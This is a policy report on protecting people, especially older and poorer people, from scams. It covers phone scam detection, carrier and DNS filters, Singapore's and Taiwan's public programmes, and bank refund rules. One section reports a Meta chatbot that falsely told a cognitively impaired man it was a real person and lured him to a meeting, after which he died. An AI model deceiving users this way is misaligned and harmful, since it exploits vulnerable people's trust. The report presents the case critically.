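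The five Android phones flagged the generic texts and emails, while the iPhone 17 Pro Max flagged none of them. No phone flagged the custom texts and emails, and their links stayed clickable, though every phone had some protection in its web browser.

So a better phone protected people against familiar attacks, but much less against the individually written ones that AI makes easy to produce. The tests predate Google's Enhanced protection and Apple's iOS 27 feature, which are both meant to catch scams that a list of known links would miss. Sending the same custom messages to phones with the new settings on and off would be an easy way to check whether they do.

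Other comparisons are less reliable. Leviathan Security Group's *October 2025 Mobile Platform Security & Fraud Prevention Assessment* (2025), which states that Google commissioned it, gave Google's Pixel 10 Pro 31 out of 33 points and the iPhone 17 Pro 23.25. Farafonova, Pastor Nieto and Pareek (2025) of Google write in *How Android provides the most effective protection to keep you safe* that the assessment covered free features that are on by default. They also list scam detection among the strengths it found, although Google's Scam Detection for calls is off by default.

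Farafonova and colleagues also report a survey by Google and the polling company YouGov of about 5,000 people in the United States, India and Brazil. Android users were 58 per cent more likely than iPhone users to say they had received no scam texts in the previous week. That could mean 19 per cent against 12, a gap of 7 percentage points, or 79 per cent against 50, a gap of 29. Some of the difference may arise because scammers send more texts to iPhone owners, who tend to be richer. The survey covered texts received, so it can't show whether Android users lost less money.

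### When protection stops being a purchase

The history of antivirus software gives some idea of what default protection achieves. In 2013 Microsoft estimated that about a quarter of the world's PCs had no up-to-date antivirus software, even though free products, including its own, had been available for years. Price was evidently not the main obstacle. Windows 8, released in 2012, came with antivirus that ran unless the owner installed something else, so every new Windows PC started out with protection, but owners of older PCs still had to set it up themselves.

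Email filters reach people more evenly because they run on the provider's servers. Someone reading Gmail on a ten-year-old laptop gets the same filter as someone with a new one. In 2020 researchers at Google and Stanford, led by Camelia Simoiu, studied 1.2 billion phishing and malware emails aimed at Gmail users. The odds of being targeted were about 1.6 times as high for people aged 55 to 64 as for people aged 18 to 24. People whose details had leaked in an earlier data breach had about five times the odds of those whose details had not. The odds were about a fifth lower for people who used only a mobile device, possibly because attackers preferred richer targets.

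Those figures describe who was attacked, since the study did not measure who lost money. But they show an advantage of filtering everyone's mail. People benefited from the filter even if they did not know that their details had leaked or that their age put them at greater risk, whereas an opt-in product depends on the people at greatest risk recognising that they need it.

Phone makers are still turning optional protections into defaults. After a trial in Brazil, Google decided to switch on its theft protections by default around the world. One of them locks the phone when its sensors suggest that somebody has snatched it. In most countries the change applies to new phones with Android 17 and to phones whose owners upgrade or reset them. In Britain, Mexico, Argentina and three other South American countries, it applies to every phone with Android 10 or later.

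The Dutch immobiliser rule protected new cars and left owners of old ones at higher risk for years. Software makers can avoid that by adding the protection to old devices too, as Google did in those six countries. Google calls the Brazilian trial successful but gives no figure for the thefts it prevented. Locking a stolen phone raises fewer privacy objections than analysing its owner's calls, so theft protection was easier to switch on for everyone.

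### Carriers, carers and paid apps

A phone carrier can filter a call before it reaches the handset, so the customer does not need a modern phone. Verizon, one of the largest American carriers, recommends call filtering to its older customers, along with free workshops on online safety. *Verizon targets rising phone scams against older adults* (Mitchell, 2026) also reports that people in Verizon's phishing tests clicked 40 per cent more often when approached by phone or text than when approached by email. Email has had default filters for much longer, so phone networks may have more room to improve.

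Verizon promotes the RAZ Memory Cell Phone for people who cannot use an ordinary smartphone safely. Its home screen shows large photographs of up to six trusted contacts. A carer controls the contact list through an app and can block all unknown numbers and limit texts to people on the list. The phone suits some people with dementia because they do not have to judge callers or remember warnings.

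The phone works by cutting its owner off from strangers, including honest ones. A hospital calling from an unlisted number could not get through. The owner also needs a trustworthy carer, which not everyone has.

OnGuardAI, an app that went on sale in the United States in August 2026, also depends on a relative but lets the owner answer the phone. It monitors calls and, if it detects signs of fraud, texts the user and a family member a list of warning signs and suggested actions. *OnGuardAI launches app to flag scam calls in real time* (2026) reports that company co-founder Richard Gotlieb had the idea after a scammer called his father. Gotlieb concluded that people can know the warning signs and still hand over their money.

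Texting a relative as well as the user addresses a weakness of ordinary warnings, which reach only a frightened person whose attention is on the scammer. In Brightwell's case, the text might have gone to the daughter whose accident the callers had invented, and one call from her would have ended the fraud. But the relative has to see the message in time. If the app catches 80 per cent of scam calls and the relative responds quickly to half the alerts, the relative can intervene in only 40 per cent of the calls. Users with no relative to name are the only ones who get the text, and they may ignore it.

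OnGuardAI charges a monthly or yearly subscription. Gotlieb says the business works only where carriers do not charge for call forwarding, which has kept the app from becoming widely available in Canada. There is no published measurement of the losses the app has prevented. Its most likely users are older Americans with an attentive family that can afford a subscription, many of whom already had someone to call.

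### Scams that begin with a security warning

More warnings may also create an opportunity for criminals. The FTC's *False alarm, real scam* (2025) describes frauds that work because the victim is trying to be careful. A caller claims that somebody is using the victim's bank account, or that their Social Security number has turned up in a drugs case. In other cases, a message on the victim's computer warns of a supposed security problem and gives a number to ring. The scammer then claims that the only way to keep the money safe is to move it. Some callers pretend to be from the FTC.

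People aged 60 and over filed 1,790 reports in 2020 of losing $10,000 or more to criminals posing as businesses or government agencies, and 8,269 in 2024. Reports of losses above $100,000 rose nearly sevenfold over the same period. Victims who think they are rescuing their savings have reason to transfer everything, and the FTC notes that their losses are often limited only by how much money they have.

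About 15 per cent of the people who lost $10,000 or more said the fraud began with an online advert or pop-up, typically a fake alert in the name of Microsoft or Apple. As phones show more genuine scam alerts, a fake one will look more normal. A message reading "Scam Detection has blocked a payment, call this number" would exploit people's trust in the real product. Phone makers can reduce this risk by never putting a phone number or a request for payment in a genuine alert, and by telling users so. People whose phones do not support the real alert would find the fake one hardest to recognise, because they have never seen the real one.

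The scammers also keep victims on the line to stop them talking to anyone calmer. Alerting a relative counters this better than alerting the victim. Holding the payment would also work better, but only for some payments. A third of those who lost $10,000 or more paid in cryptocurrency, often through a Bitcoin machine, and 16 per cent paid in cash. By the time a victim feeds banknotes into a machine, the bank has missed its best chance to intervene.

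### Cyberattack and the age of the phone

A household's protection against attacks on its phones' software depends mainly on how long manufacturers issue security updates and whether the household installs them.

West and Hennessy found that Google and Samsung promise seven years of security updates for their leading phones. The cheapest phone they tested, a Motorola, came with four years of updates. Many low-end phones, which they did not test, get only two or three.

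Someone who buys a phone with three years of updates and keeps it for five years goes without updates for the last two. If they sell it after two years instead, the second owner gets one year of updates, and a later buyer may get none. People who buy cheap or second-hand phones and keep them a long time are therefore protected for the shortest time.

In West and Hennessy's survey of 1,582 people in 14 countries and territories, 17 per cent had kept their previous phone for five years or more, up from 8 per cent a year earlier. The share among all phone owners is probably higher, because the survey included only people who had bought a phone in the past three years. Some owners also delay available updates. While 38 per cent install an update immediately, 14 per cent take more than a month, 6 per cent wait over six months and 2 per cent never install it.

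Since June 2025 the European Union has required phone makers to supply updates for five years after they stop selling a model, so most phones there will need at least six years of support in total. Google can also repair some parts of Android through its Play services without a full system update, which gives owners of older phones some protection after the manufacturer stops updating them.

Home routers have the same problem, but fewer people notice it. A phone prompts its owner to update, whereas a router can stay in use for ten years without anyone knowing that its maker has stopped issuing security updates. An AI assistant could at least identify the model and advise the household to replace it, but this would only help people who can afford a new one.

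### Who gets the strongest cyber models

AI is also becoming good at finding software flaws, and the companies that build the strongest models have started to choose who may use them. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview from public release because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations therefore had about two months' head start, and a longer one for any capabilities the safeguards still block.

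This arrangement makes good sense for households. Hardly anyone could use such a model to repair their own phone, but a company that maintains an operating system can use it to protect every supported phone at once. Owners receive the protection in an ordinary update and don't have to know that an AI was involved.

Owners of unsupported phones get no updates. Attackers can compare the repaired software with the old version to find the flaw, then use it against devices that still have it. The faster AI helps companies find and repair flaws, the more flaws attackers will be able to discover this way. A programme that makes most phones safer could therefore increase the danger to the oldest ones. How often this happens would depend on how many flaws old and new versions share, and on whether attackers think the owners of old phones are worth targeting.

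Schools, hospitals and water utilities are frequent targets, and many cannot afford even basic security tools. A company deciding whom to trust with a powerful hacking model will tend to prefer organisations with skilled staff and good security, because attackers could steal access from a careless one. This precaution is reasonable, but it gives the best new tools to organisations that were already better protected than most, while a small hospital has to wait for its suppliers to pass on the benefit.

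Opening access to everyone would help attackers straight away, but it would not help the hospital much if it has nobody to run the model. Giving early access to the firms that write and manage software for many small hospitals looks more promising, especially if it comes with funding to install the repairs. This matters to individuals too, because thieves who steal a patient's records from a hospital can use the details to write a convincing scam message, and the patient's own assistant could not have prevented the theft.

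### Whose side the assistant is on

Nearly all the warnings described here are about strangers. They don't show whether an assistant would also warn its owner about the company that made it. A Reuters report from August 2025 shows why this matters. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey, had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. A Meta chatbot with the persona of a young woman repeatedly told him it was a real person and gave him an address in New York where they could meet. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and later died of his injuries.

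The chatbot was a product operating on a large company's own platform. It reached him through Facebook Messenger, so a filter for unknown callers could not have stopped it. Unlike in a fraud case, no criminal was involved and nobody was trying to take his savings. But a loyal assistant would have told him the one fact he needed, that the woman did not exist.

A company has a reason not to build that assistant if its chatbots keep people talking or it earns money from adverts for doubtful investments. This conflict of interest led Kapoor and colleagues to propose agents that answer only to their users. Even without deciding to mislead anyone, a firm could spend more effort on detecting scam calls, which cost it nothing to block, than on detecting harmful adverts, which it is paid to run.

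Outside testers could measure the difference by showing an assistant the same fake investment offer as an advert on its maker's platform and on a rival's, and counting how often it warns about each. They could run a similar test with companion chatbots that claim to be human. Until someone runs these tests, buyers can judge an assistant by little more than its maker's reputation, and a person in Wongbandue's condition could not be expected to do even that.

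## Public programmes: what happens when governments supply the protection

A government does not sell adverts or companion chatbots, so it has less reason than a technology company to avoid warning people about them. Several governments provide some free protection through apps, blocks inside phone and broadband networks, and phone lines with trained staff. Reported losses have fallen in Singapore and Taiwan, two of the most active countries, but both made many changes at once, so the cause is hard to identify. Losses among older Singaporeans have stayed almost the same. Publicly funded AI assistants are at a much earlier stage.

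### Why the public might pay

Protection that attackers cannot see also helps people who didn't pay for it, as the hidden car trackers did, so people buying for themselves will buy too little. The price can also exceed the benefit. In the earlier example of retirees and low-paid workers, an $80 assistant saved the average worker only $20 a year. If a government could buy the same assistant in bulk for $15 a person, the money saved would alone justify the purchase.

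The people least able to pay may also be among the most exposed. National Seniors Australia's *Older Australians’ experiences of online scams* (2025) reports that scammers had caught 47 per cent of respondents with the tightest finances and 24 per cent of those with the most comfortable. Age made no significant difference. Losing money to a scam can strain someone's finances, so this does not prove that poverty came first.

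A public body can also combine information that banks and households hold separately. In a Singapore trial, police gave banks details of accounts linked to scams. For each account, the banks found at least one more scam account that nobody had reported, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026).

### Singapore's ScamShield

Singapore launched ScamShield for iPhones in November 2020 and for Android phones in September 2022. The free app blocks calls from known scam numbers and flags suspicious texts. The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$385.6mil in first half of 2024* (2024) describes a relaunch that added AI. Users can now upload a screenshot of a WhatsApp or Telegram message to check whether it is likely to be a scam.

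By mid-2026 people had downloaded ScamShield 1.61 million times in Singapore, which has about six million people. The download count overstates the app's reach because one person can install it on several devices, and the government did not count unique users when members of parliament asked about take-up (Ministry of Home Affairs' *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Questions on Effectiveness of ScamShield in Preventing Scams* (2023)). About 76,000 people a month, just over 1 per cent of the population, use the app to check something. More than 100,000 Android users a month get at least one alert without having to ask.

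In Singapore, older people have taken up security apps more than younger people. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA’s 2024 Cybersecurity Public Awareness Survey Shows an Improvement* (2025) covers 1,050 people. Among those aged 45 and over, the share with at least one security app rose from about 45 per cent in 2022 to over 70 per cent in 2024, while among younger people it stayed at about 55 per cent. Scam blockers such as ScamShield were the most common kind. Chatbot use, by contrast, is higher among younger people. However, 45 is a low threshold for "older", and the agency gives no figures by income.

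People aged 65 and over were the only age group with more scam victims in 2025 than in 2024, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Trends in scam cases involving seniors and measures to improve asset recovery* (2026). In the first half of 2026 fewer of them fell victim than a year earlier, but their average loss rose from S$35,374 to S$42,347. These figures imply that they lost roughly S$100 million in each of these half-years, while losses across all victims fell by 18 per cent.

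One reason may be the kind of fraud they face. People aged 65 and over made up 41 per cent of the victims of scammers posing as government officials. Those scammers often have victims hand over cash, gold or watches in person, and no app can block that. In four-fifths of all reported scams, the victims made the transfer themselves.

Whether ScamShield appears to have reduced fraud depends on the starting date. Reported scam cases nearly doubled from 13,576 in the first half of 2022 to 26,563 in the first half of 2024, while the app was spreading. They had fallen to 16,821 by the first half of 2026, as it spread further. The police credit "multiple factors" for the fall. Over the same period, Singapore also gave orders to Apple, Google and Meta, limited how many SIM cards one person can hold, and introduced caning for scammers.

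Scams that began with a phone call fell by 49 per cent in the past year, accounting for more than half of the total fall in cases. ScamShield blocks such calls, but phone companies also stopped over 70 million suspected scam calls in six months without customers having to install anything.

For its first 22 months, the app was available only on iPhones. If the police had recorded which phone each victim used, they could have used this staggered launch to separate the app's effect from other influences on losses. They could have checked whether losses fell among iPhone owners relative to Android owners, and whether the difference shrank once Android owners got the app too.

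### Taiwan's volunteers

Taiwan's Fraudbuster Web protects even people who have never heard of it, because platforms remove what officials confirm as fraud. Anyone can report a suspicious advert, message or website, and officials check the report. By July 2026 the service had received 1.1 million reports and confirmed about half of them, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026). Yet fewer than 70,000 of Taiwan's 23 million people had downloaded its app, and eight people had each filed more than 10,000 reports. In a 15-day trial in 2024, 12,501 people downloaded the app but only 1,547 reported anything (Taipei Times, 2024).

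Low take-up matters much less here than it does for ScamShield. Finding a scam advert is a best-shot problem in Varian's sense, so one careful person can protect rich and poor alike. Takedowns are also cheap, now costing about NT$111 (roughly US$3.50) each, according to CNA's *數發部網路詐騙通報破百萬 下架成本降至每件111元* (2026). At that price, the half-million takedowns so far would have cost about NT$55 million, though the early ones cost more. People in Taiwan still lose about NT$30 million every day to fake investment schemes alone.

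Those schemes used to take NT$200 million to NT$300 million a day. The table shows how reported fraud changed between August 2024, when Taiwan set up a central anti-fraud command, and August 2026. The figures come from a police dashboard, as reported in *數字會說話！「打詐有成」兩年財損狂降71% 一頁式購物暴增733%成新威脅* (魯闍, 2026).

| Type of fraud | Change in monthly cases | Change in monthly losses |
|---|---|---|
| Fake investments | −83% | −89% |
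| Fake buyers who defraud sellers | −84% | −84% |
| Romance and investment | −40% | −46% |
| Fake police and prosecutors | −18% | −35% |
| Fake shops and social media posts | +56% | +733% |
| All phone and online fraud | −43% | −71% |

The government credits the fall in investment fraud to sweeps of online adverts, questions from bank staff at the counter, and faster freezing of suspect accounts. Data from the ministry's own scanner support the claim about adverts. The scanner found 77,484 high-risk financial adverts in the worst week of 2024 and about 388 a week in June 2026. Some adverts may now escape the scanner more easily, but that would not explain why people also reported far fewer losses.

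Still, some of the fall might have happened anyway. Governments tend to set up a new command when fraud is unusually bad, and unusually bad figures often improve by themselves. Scammers also changed their methods. In a survey by the maker of the Whoscall app and GASA (2026), an anti-scam industry alliance, the share of people in Taiwan who encountered scams by phone fell from 50 to 44 per cent in a year, while the share for email rose from 37 to 44 per cent.

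The benefits were also uneven. Only people with savings can lose large sums to fake investments, but anyone might buy fruit or household goods from a fake shop. Judging from the table's figures, the share of all losses due to fake shops and posts grew from about 0.3 per cent to 9 per cent. A government that judged its programme by total losses would see a great success and miss the growing number of ordinary shoppers who lost smaller sums.

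In August 2026 Taiwan added warnings that appear when someone opens a site that officials have confirmed as fraudulent but not yet blocked. Five private companies deliver them. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Real-Time Website Alerts Go Live!*, Whoscall can warn its nearly ten million users, but some of the other services warn only subscribers or customers on certain broadband plans. The public pays to identify the sites, but people whom none of these services cover have to wait for protection until a site is blocked.

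### Filters inside the network

Before a phone can open a website, it has to look up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). A protective DNS service withholds the addresses of known malicious sites, so their pages don't load.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has offered protective DNS to public bodies as part of a programme it began in 2017. The programme aims to protect most people in Britain from most of the damage caused by common cyberattacks, without them having to do anything, according to NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence The 6th Year*. But Infoblox, which sells DNS security, complained to Ofcom that schools and the health service had protective DNS while ordinary citizens had no equivalent.

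A newer scheme, Share and Defend, partly fills that gap. Since May 2024, the NCSC has collected details of malicious sites and passed them to internet providers, which block them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's Cyber Service for Telcos Blocks One Billion Malicious Site Attempts*. The scheme covers 46 million mobile users and 12 million fixed-line subscribers, and by April 2026 BT and its mobile network EE had blocked more than a billion clicks, according to Computer Weekly's *BT has now blocked over a billion clicks to malicious websites*.

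Customers need no new phone, app or interest in security, so income and age should make little difference within any one network. But joining is voluntary for providers, so at first a household's protection depended on which provider it used. The Record reported that the scheme began with BT and Jisc, which serves universities, while Vodafone and TalkTalk were still preparing to receive the lists.

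A billion blocked clicks also means far fewer than a billion prevented frauds, because one person may click the same link several times and many who reach a phishing page leave without typing anything. To estimate the effect on fraud, banks could compare their customers' fraud losses before and after each provider started blocking, since providers joined at different times.

Canadian Shield and DNS4EU offer similar filtering free to anyone who wants it. The non-profit that manages Canada's .ca addresses has run Canadian Shield since 2020, and the European Union helped pay for DNS4EU, which opened to the public in 2025. To use either one, people generally have to change a setting on their router or device, or install an app. People who know what a DNS setting is and care enough to change it probably need the service less than most.

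None of these filters would have helped Sharon Brightwell, because her callers never sent her to a website. They also miss malicious sites that nobody has identified yet, a weakness that grows as AI makes new sites cheaper to build.

### Someone to call, and someone who calls first

A helpline suits people who would rather talk to a person than use an app. AARP, a non-profit membership organisation, runs a free one in the United States, with trained specialists who give advice and emotional support to callers, including relatives (AARP, 2026). Singapore's government runs a similar line around the clock. It takes about 500 calls a day, and 84 per cent of callers want to know whether something is a scam. At that rate, it handles about 76,000 checks in six months, or four to five for every scam case reported to the police.

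Staff cost more than software, but a single call can save a lot of money. If, hypothetically, each call costs $20 and each prevented fraud saves $8,000, the line breaks even when one call in 400 prevents a fraud. Taiwan plans to add AI to its 165 police hotline in 2027 and 2028 for transcripts, summaries and automated customer service, according to Washinmura's *MOI* (2026). This could shorten queues, but a frightened caller who reaches a machine may lose the main advantage of speaking to a person.

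Helplines, ScamShield's screenshot checker and GuardSec help only victims who already have doubts. Singapore's Anti-Scam Centre, a police unit, also contacts people who have not asked for help. The Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026) describes a two-month operation in which the police and five banks sent over 3,800 texts to about 3,300 customers who seemed to be in the middle of a scam. The police estimate that this prevented more than S$38 million in losses.

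The estimated saving of about S$38 million comes to about S$63,000 for each scam attempt stopped, compared with an average loss of about S$24,000 per reported case in the first half of 2026. The banks may have picked out customers who were losing unusually large sums, and the estimate may assume that every victim would have kept paying until their money ran out. Even if the true figure were a tenth as large, S$3.8 million would be a lot to save with a few thousand texts.

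Some scam victims don't believe police warnings and keep paying. Since July 2025 Singapore's police have been able to order banks to restrict these victims' accounts. They had issued 18 such orders by the end of June 2026, which suggests that they treat the power as a last resort. A private assistant could not impose such a restriction on an owner who can switch it off.

Other public help comes after the victim has paid. The Free Press Journal (2026) reports that India's government told parliament its fraud-reporting system had saved more than ₹111 billion (well over US$1 billion) across 3.28 million complaints by June 2026. Singapore's police froze S$97.7 million of stolen money in the first half of 2026, but victims did not necessarily get it back, and the police do not track recoveries by age. Systems like these favour people who complain quickly, and in the American court cases, residents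 of Black and Hispanic areas filed far fewer complaints per victim.

People without a relative to watch out for them need someone else to do it. Members of Singapore's compulsory retirement savings scheme can now name up to two trusted contacts, who receive copies of notices about important transactions. This works like OnGuardAI's texts to relatives and needs no subscription, but members must still have someone to name. For those who have no one, the nearest substitute is face-to-face help. Singapore has reached over 210,000 older people since 2021 through digital ambassadors, banks and community groups, and holds workshops at community centres where students help them with apps. Elsewhere, public libraries would be a good place to offer the same help. Teaching has limits, however, because surveys quoted by The Star found that many Singaporeans knew about protective measures but did not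 adopt them, or adopted one and assumed it was enough.

### A public AI assistant

The programmes above don't give people an assistant that can follow a months-long romance scam or hold a payment. Governments have started to arrange free access to general chatbots, but usually for other reasons. Estonia's AI Leap programme, announced in 2025, aimed to give about 20,000 upper-secondary students and 3,000 teachers free access to an AI assistant for schoolwork, though teenagers are not the group most likely to go without a chatbot. In Britain, the Guardian reported in August 2025 that a minister and OpenAI's chief executive had discussed giving every resident premium ChatGPT, at a cost of up to £2 billion, or nearly £30 a person. The minister apparently never took the idea very seriously, and the chatbot would not have screened calls.

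Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, has proposed a baseline service that gives everyone at least a basic agent acting for them. For fraud, it would be better to define the baseline by what the agent can do than by which model it uses, since a model chosen today would soon be out of date. The agent might have to check a caller against the bank's records, pause a large payment, alert a trusted contact and receive updates as quickly as the paid version. This baseline could stop most scams that depend on a lie the agent can check, though it would help less in a negotiation.

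In *Private Again*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) make the more ambitious argument that access should be treated as a civil right. They write about price discrimination rather than fraud. They expect AI agents to let people shop anonymously, using single-use cards and parcel lockers, so that a shop cannot raise its price because of the buyer's postcode or inferred race. Early users will mostly be wealthy and good with technology. Shops will go on profiling everyone else, so the harm will be concentrated on them. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that access should not depend on the ability to pay, and suggest that governments could provide or subsidise the agents, or require large platforms to offer them free.

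Public provision of defensive AI has been compared with public libraries, which provide free internet access, and with American rules that subsidise phone service for people who could not otherwise afford it. The closest comparison is with *Gideon v. Wainwright*, the 1963 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must provide a lawyer for a defendant too poor to hire one. A lawyer protects a person against an opponent, which is nearer to what a defensive assistant does than supplying a useful service, as a library does.

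A right to a lawyer does not guarantee a good one, and many American public defenders have far more cases than they can handle. A right to an AI assistant could likewise leave people with a poor one if the law set no minimum standard of quality.

Harm from fraud is less certain to concentrate on people without agents than harm from higher prices. A shop can charge more to every customer it can see has no agent, at no extra cost, but scammers shift to unprotected people only under certain conditions, such as having too few callers to reach everyone. The case for public provision doesn't depend on this shift, because people who cannot afford protection are worse off without it even if attackers never change their targets.

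Anonymous agents would also help criminals. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that providers keep records that only a court could open, and that insurance or a compensation fund pay victims when anonymity makes investigation impractical.

Paying for the assistants would not guarantee that online services let them act for their users. Pattison and colleagues argue that anyone entitled to use an online service should normally be able to send an authorised agent instead, and that platforms should disclose any restrictions and limit them to concrete risks. They accept fraud prevention as a legitimate reason for restrictions. A bank must be able to tell a customer's assistant from a thief's, so a public scheme would need a reliable way for assistants to prove whom they work for.

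### Surveillance and distrust

An assistant that reads messages and listens to calls would be an excellent tool for government surveillance. In India, people objected strongly to a much less intrusive app, Sanchar Saathi, which blocks stolen phones and takes reports of fraud. The government ordered phone makers to install it permanently on new devices, then revoked the order in December 2025 after opponents called it a potential snooping app. The Week's *Sanchar Saathi app* (2026) reports 17.7 million downloads since January 2025, in a country of about 1.4 billion people. Compulsory installation would have solved the low take-up, but it was also what people objected to most.

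Design can answer part of the objection. GovInsider's *Meet Singapore’s latest weapon against scams* explains that the early ScamShield used an Apple system that passed it only messages from unknown senders, so it never handled texts from family and friends. An AI model that runs on the phone, as Google's call detection does, could keep conversations from the state altogether. But that would again leave out people whose phones are too weak to run it.

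Filters also raise concerns about censorship. In December 2025 Taiwan blocked access to Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform that had refused to meet its security requirements. It did this partly by having the DNS stop giving out the platform's address. By July 2026 fraud cases on the platform were 80 per cent lower than a year earlier, but honest users had lost access too. Protective DNS uses the same technique, which can block a fake bank's website in minutes and could block a newspaper's just as quickly. The blocklist therefore needs independent oversight and a quick appeals process.

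Distrust could keep the people who most need help away from public programmes. Raval found lower general trust among Black and Hispanic Americans, though not lower trust in government officials. Immigrants who fear deportation or people who owe taxes may have more specific reasons to avoid a government app. Network filters reach them without requiring them to agree to anything new. A publicly funded charity or community group might be a better provider of protection that needs access to private messages.

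### Mistakes, monopoly and quality

If everyone had the same public assistant, an attacker who found a way past it could reach everyone at once, and an outage would leave everyone unprotected. Its mistakes could also affect people across the country. Singapore's system analyses over 600,000 websites a day. If nearly all of them are harmless and it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would flag about 600 legitimate sites daily, so somebody has to check flagged sites before blocking them. In Taiwan, a legislator described a person whose bank account was suspended for about two years, and neither the bank nor the government offered compensation (Taipei Times, 2025). Even two weeks without an account would be hard for a small trader or someone living on benefits.

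Sharing public intelligence with several competing services, as Taiwan does, reduces the risk that one failure affects everyone. It also addresses much of the worry that a free public product would drive out better private ones, because it gives private firms better data. Where the state does supply an assistant, the assistant could switch itself off when the owner installs a rival, as the antivirus in Windows 8 did.

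A public tool can also work badly. The App Store page for *ScamShield* shows a rating of 3.3 out of 5 from 38 people. One reviewer who relies on a screen reader could not set the app up, and another found it unfriendly to elderly users. A few dozen reviews are weak evidence about an app with 1.61 million downloads, and people with complaints are more likely to write them. But a public service is supposed to fill the gap for blind and older people, among others. A government that offers the tool as everyone's protection cannot justify neglecting them on the grounds that they are too few to design for, as a private company might.

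## Liability rules: what happens when banks, carriers and platforms must pay

Liability rules move the cost of a fraud from the victim to an intermediary, usually a bank. A refund reduces the harm even to a victim who owns no defensive tool, such as a blind customer who cannot set up a public app. A firm that has to pay refunds also has a reason to stop fraud against all its customers.

British banks have had to refund most victims of authorised payment fraud since October 2024. Victims now get back a larger share of their losses, and losses seem to have fallen, though some fraud has probably moved to payments the rule does not cover. Singapore, Australia and the European Union have chosen narrower rules or rules that have not yet taken effect.

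### Why a firm that pays has a reason to prevent fraud

Suppose a bank's average customer loses £10 a year to fraudulent transfers, and a new check costing 70p a customer would prevent £1 of that loss. A bank that refunds all such losses buys the check because it saves £1 a customer in refunds, while a bank that refunds nothing would spend the 70p and save nothing. Customers of the first bank benefit without knowing that the check exists.

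If the sending and receiving banks split the refund equally, the sending bank saves only 50p by preventing a £1 fraud, so it has no financial reason to spend 70p to prevent it. But the receiving bank, which used to lose nothing when a criminal collected money through one of its accounts, now has a reason to look for such accounts.

Credit cards are the oldest example. American law limits a cardholder's loss to $50 when a thief uses the card, and lets the cardholder dispute a charge for goods that never arrived. The limit for a debit card can rise to $500 or disappear if the customer is slow to report the theft. Someone who gives a scammer cash or a gift card number usually has no right to a refund.

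In 2006 the security researchers Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore compared how countries settled disputes over cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, while in Britain the burden of proof fell on the customer. Anderson and Moore argued that this made British banks careless, and that they suffered more fraud than American banks despite spending more on security.

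Tying refunds to the payment method also protects some communities better than others. In *Serving Communities of Color*, the FTC found that fraud victims in majority-Black and majority-Latino communities more often reported paying by cash, cryptocurrency, money order or debit card. In majority-White communities, credit cards accounted for the largest share of reports. These figures come from complaints, and the type of fraud partly determines how people pay. Still, credit card protections only help people who have a credit card, and the court cases Raval studied had more victims per head in areas with worse credit scores.

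### Four sets of rules

Britain's rule covers authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the British term for authorised payment fraud by bank transfer. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, sets out the terms. The victim's bank generally has to pay within five business days, and the receiving bank covers half. The maximum is £85,000 per claim, and the victim's bank may deduct an excess of up to £100.

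A bank can refuse to reimburse customers who took too little care, for example by disregarding a relevant warning or reporting the fraud late. It cannot refuse on these grounds, or deduct the excess, when a vulnerable customer's circumstances materially affected their ability to protect themselves. That should help many people with dementia, who are among the least able to use an assistant. The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or most transfers between a person's own accounts.

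Under Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, victims are compensated only when a firm has failed in a specific duty. The framework covers phishing in which a victim enters login details on a fake website and a thief uses them to make a payment. Banks must, for instance, block risky transactions for 12 hours after somebody activates a new digital security token, and phone companies must filter out texts containing known malicious links. A bank that failed in its duties bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company did not, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the victim gets nothing under the framework, which also excludes payments that victims make themselves, as they did in four-fifths of Singapore's reported scams.

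Australia's Scams Prevention Framework will require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take "reasonable steps" against scams. The maximum penalty is A$50 million per breach, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026). Victims will be able to seek compensation from firms that break the rules, in court if necessary. Firms have had to join an outside dispute scheme since September 2026, but most of their duties start on 31 March 2027, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm. In May the government proposed automatic compensation for verified losses below A$3,000.

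EU banks already have to refund payments that the customer did not authorise. *Payment services* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2026) describes a Polish woman who lost about €700 after entering her login details on a fake bank website. The court ruled that a bank must refund such a customer immediately, but can try to recover the money afterwards by proving that the customer was grossly negligent.

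The EU's new Payment Services Regulation would extend refunds to victims tricked by a criminal posing as their bank. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) notes that this extension does not cover criminals posing as a relative, police officer or investment adviser. Platforms that fail to remove fraudulent content after learning of it will be liable to banks that refunded the victims, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*.

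The regulation is not yet law. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the member states' governments approved it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October. The European Parliament is due to hold its final vote on 14 December 2026. The refunds start 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so probably not before autumn 2028.

| Rules | Who pays | Which frauds | Main exclusions | Status in December 2026 |
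|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Sending and receiving banks, half each | Victims tricked into a domestic bank transfer | Payments abroad, crypto exchanges, careless customers | In force |
| Singapore | Bank or phone company that failed in a duty | Phishing in which the thief makes the payment | Payments that victims make themselves | In force |
| Australia | Bank, phone company or platform that broke the rules | Scams in general | Losses that no firm's breach caused | Main duties start in March 2027 |
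| EU (new rule) | The victim's bank | Criminals posing as that bank | Other impersonation, gross negligence | Awaiting final vote |

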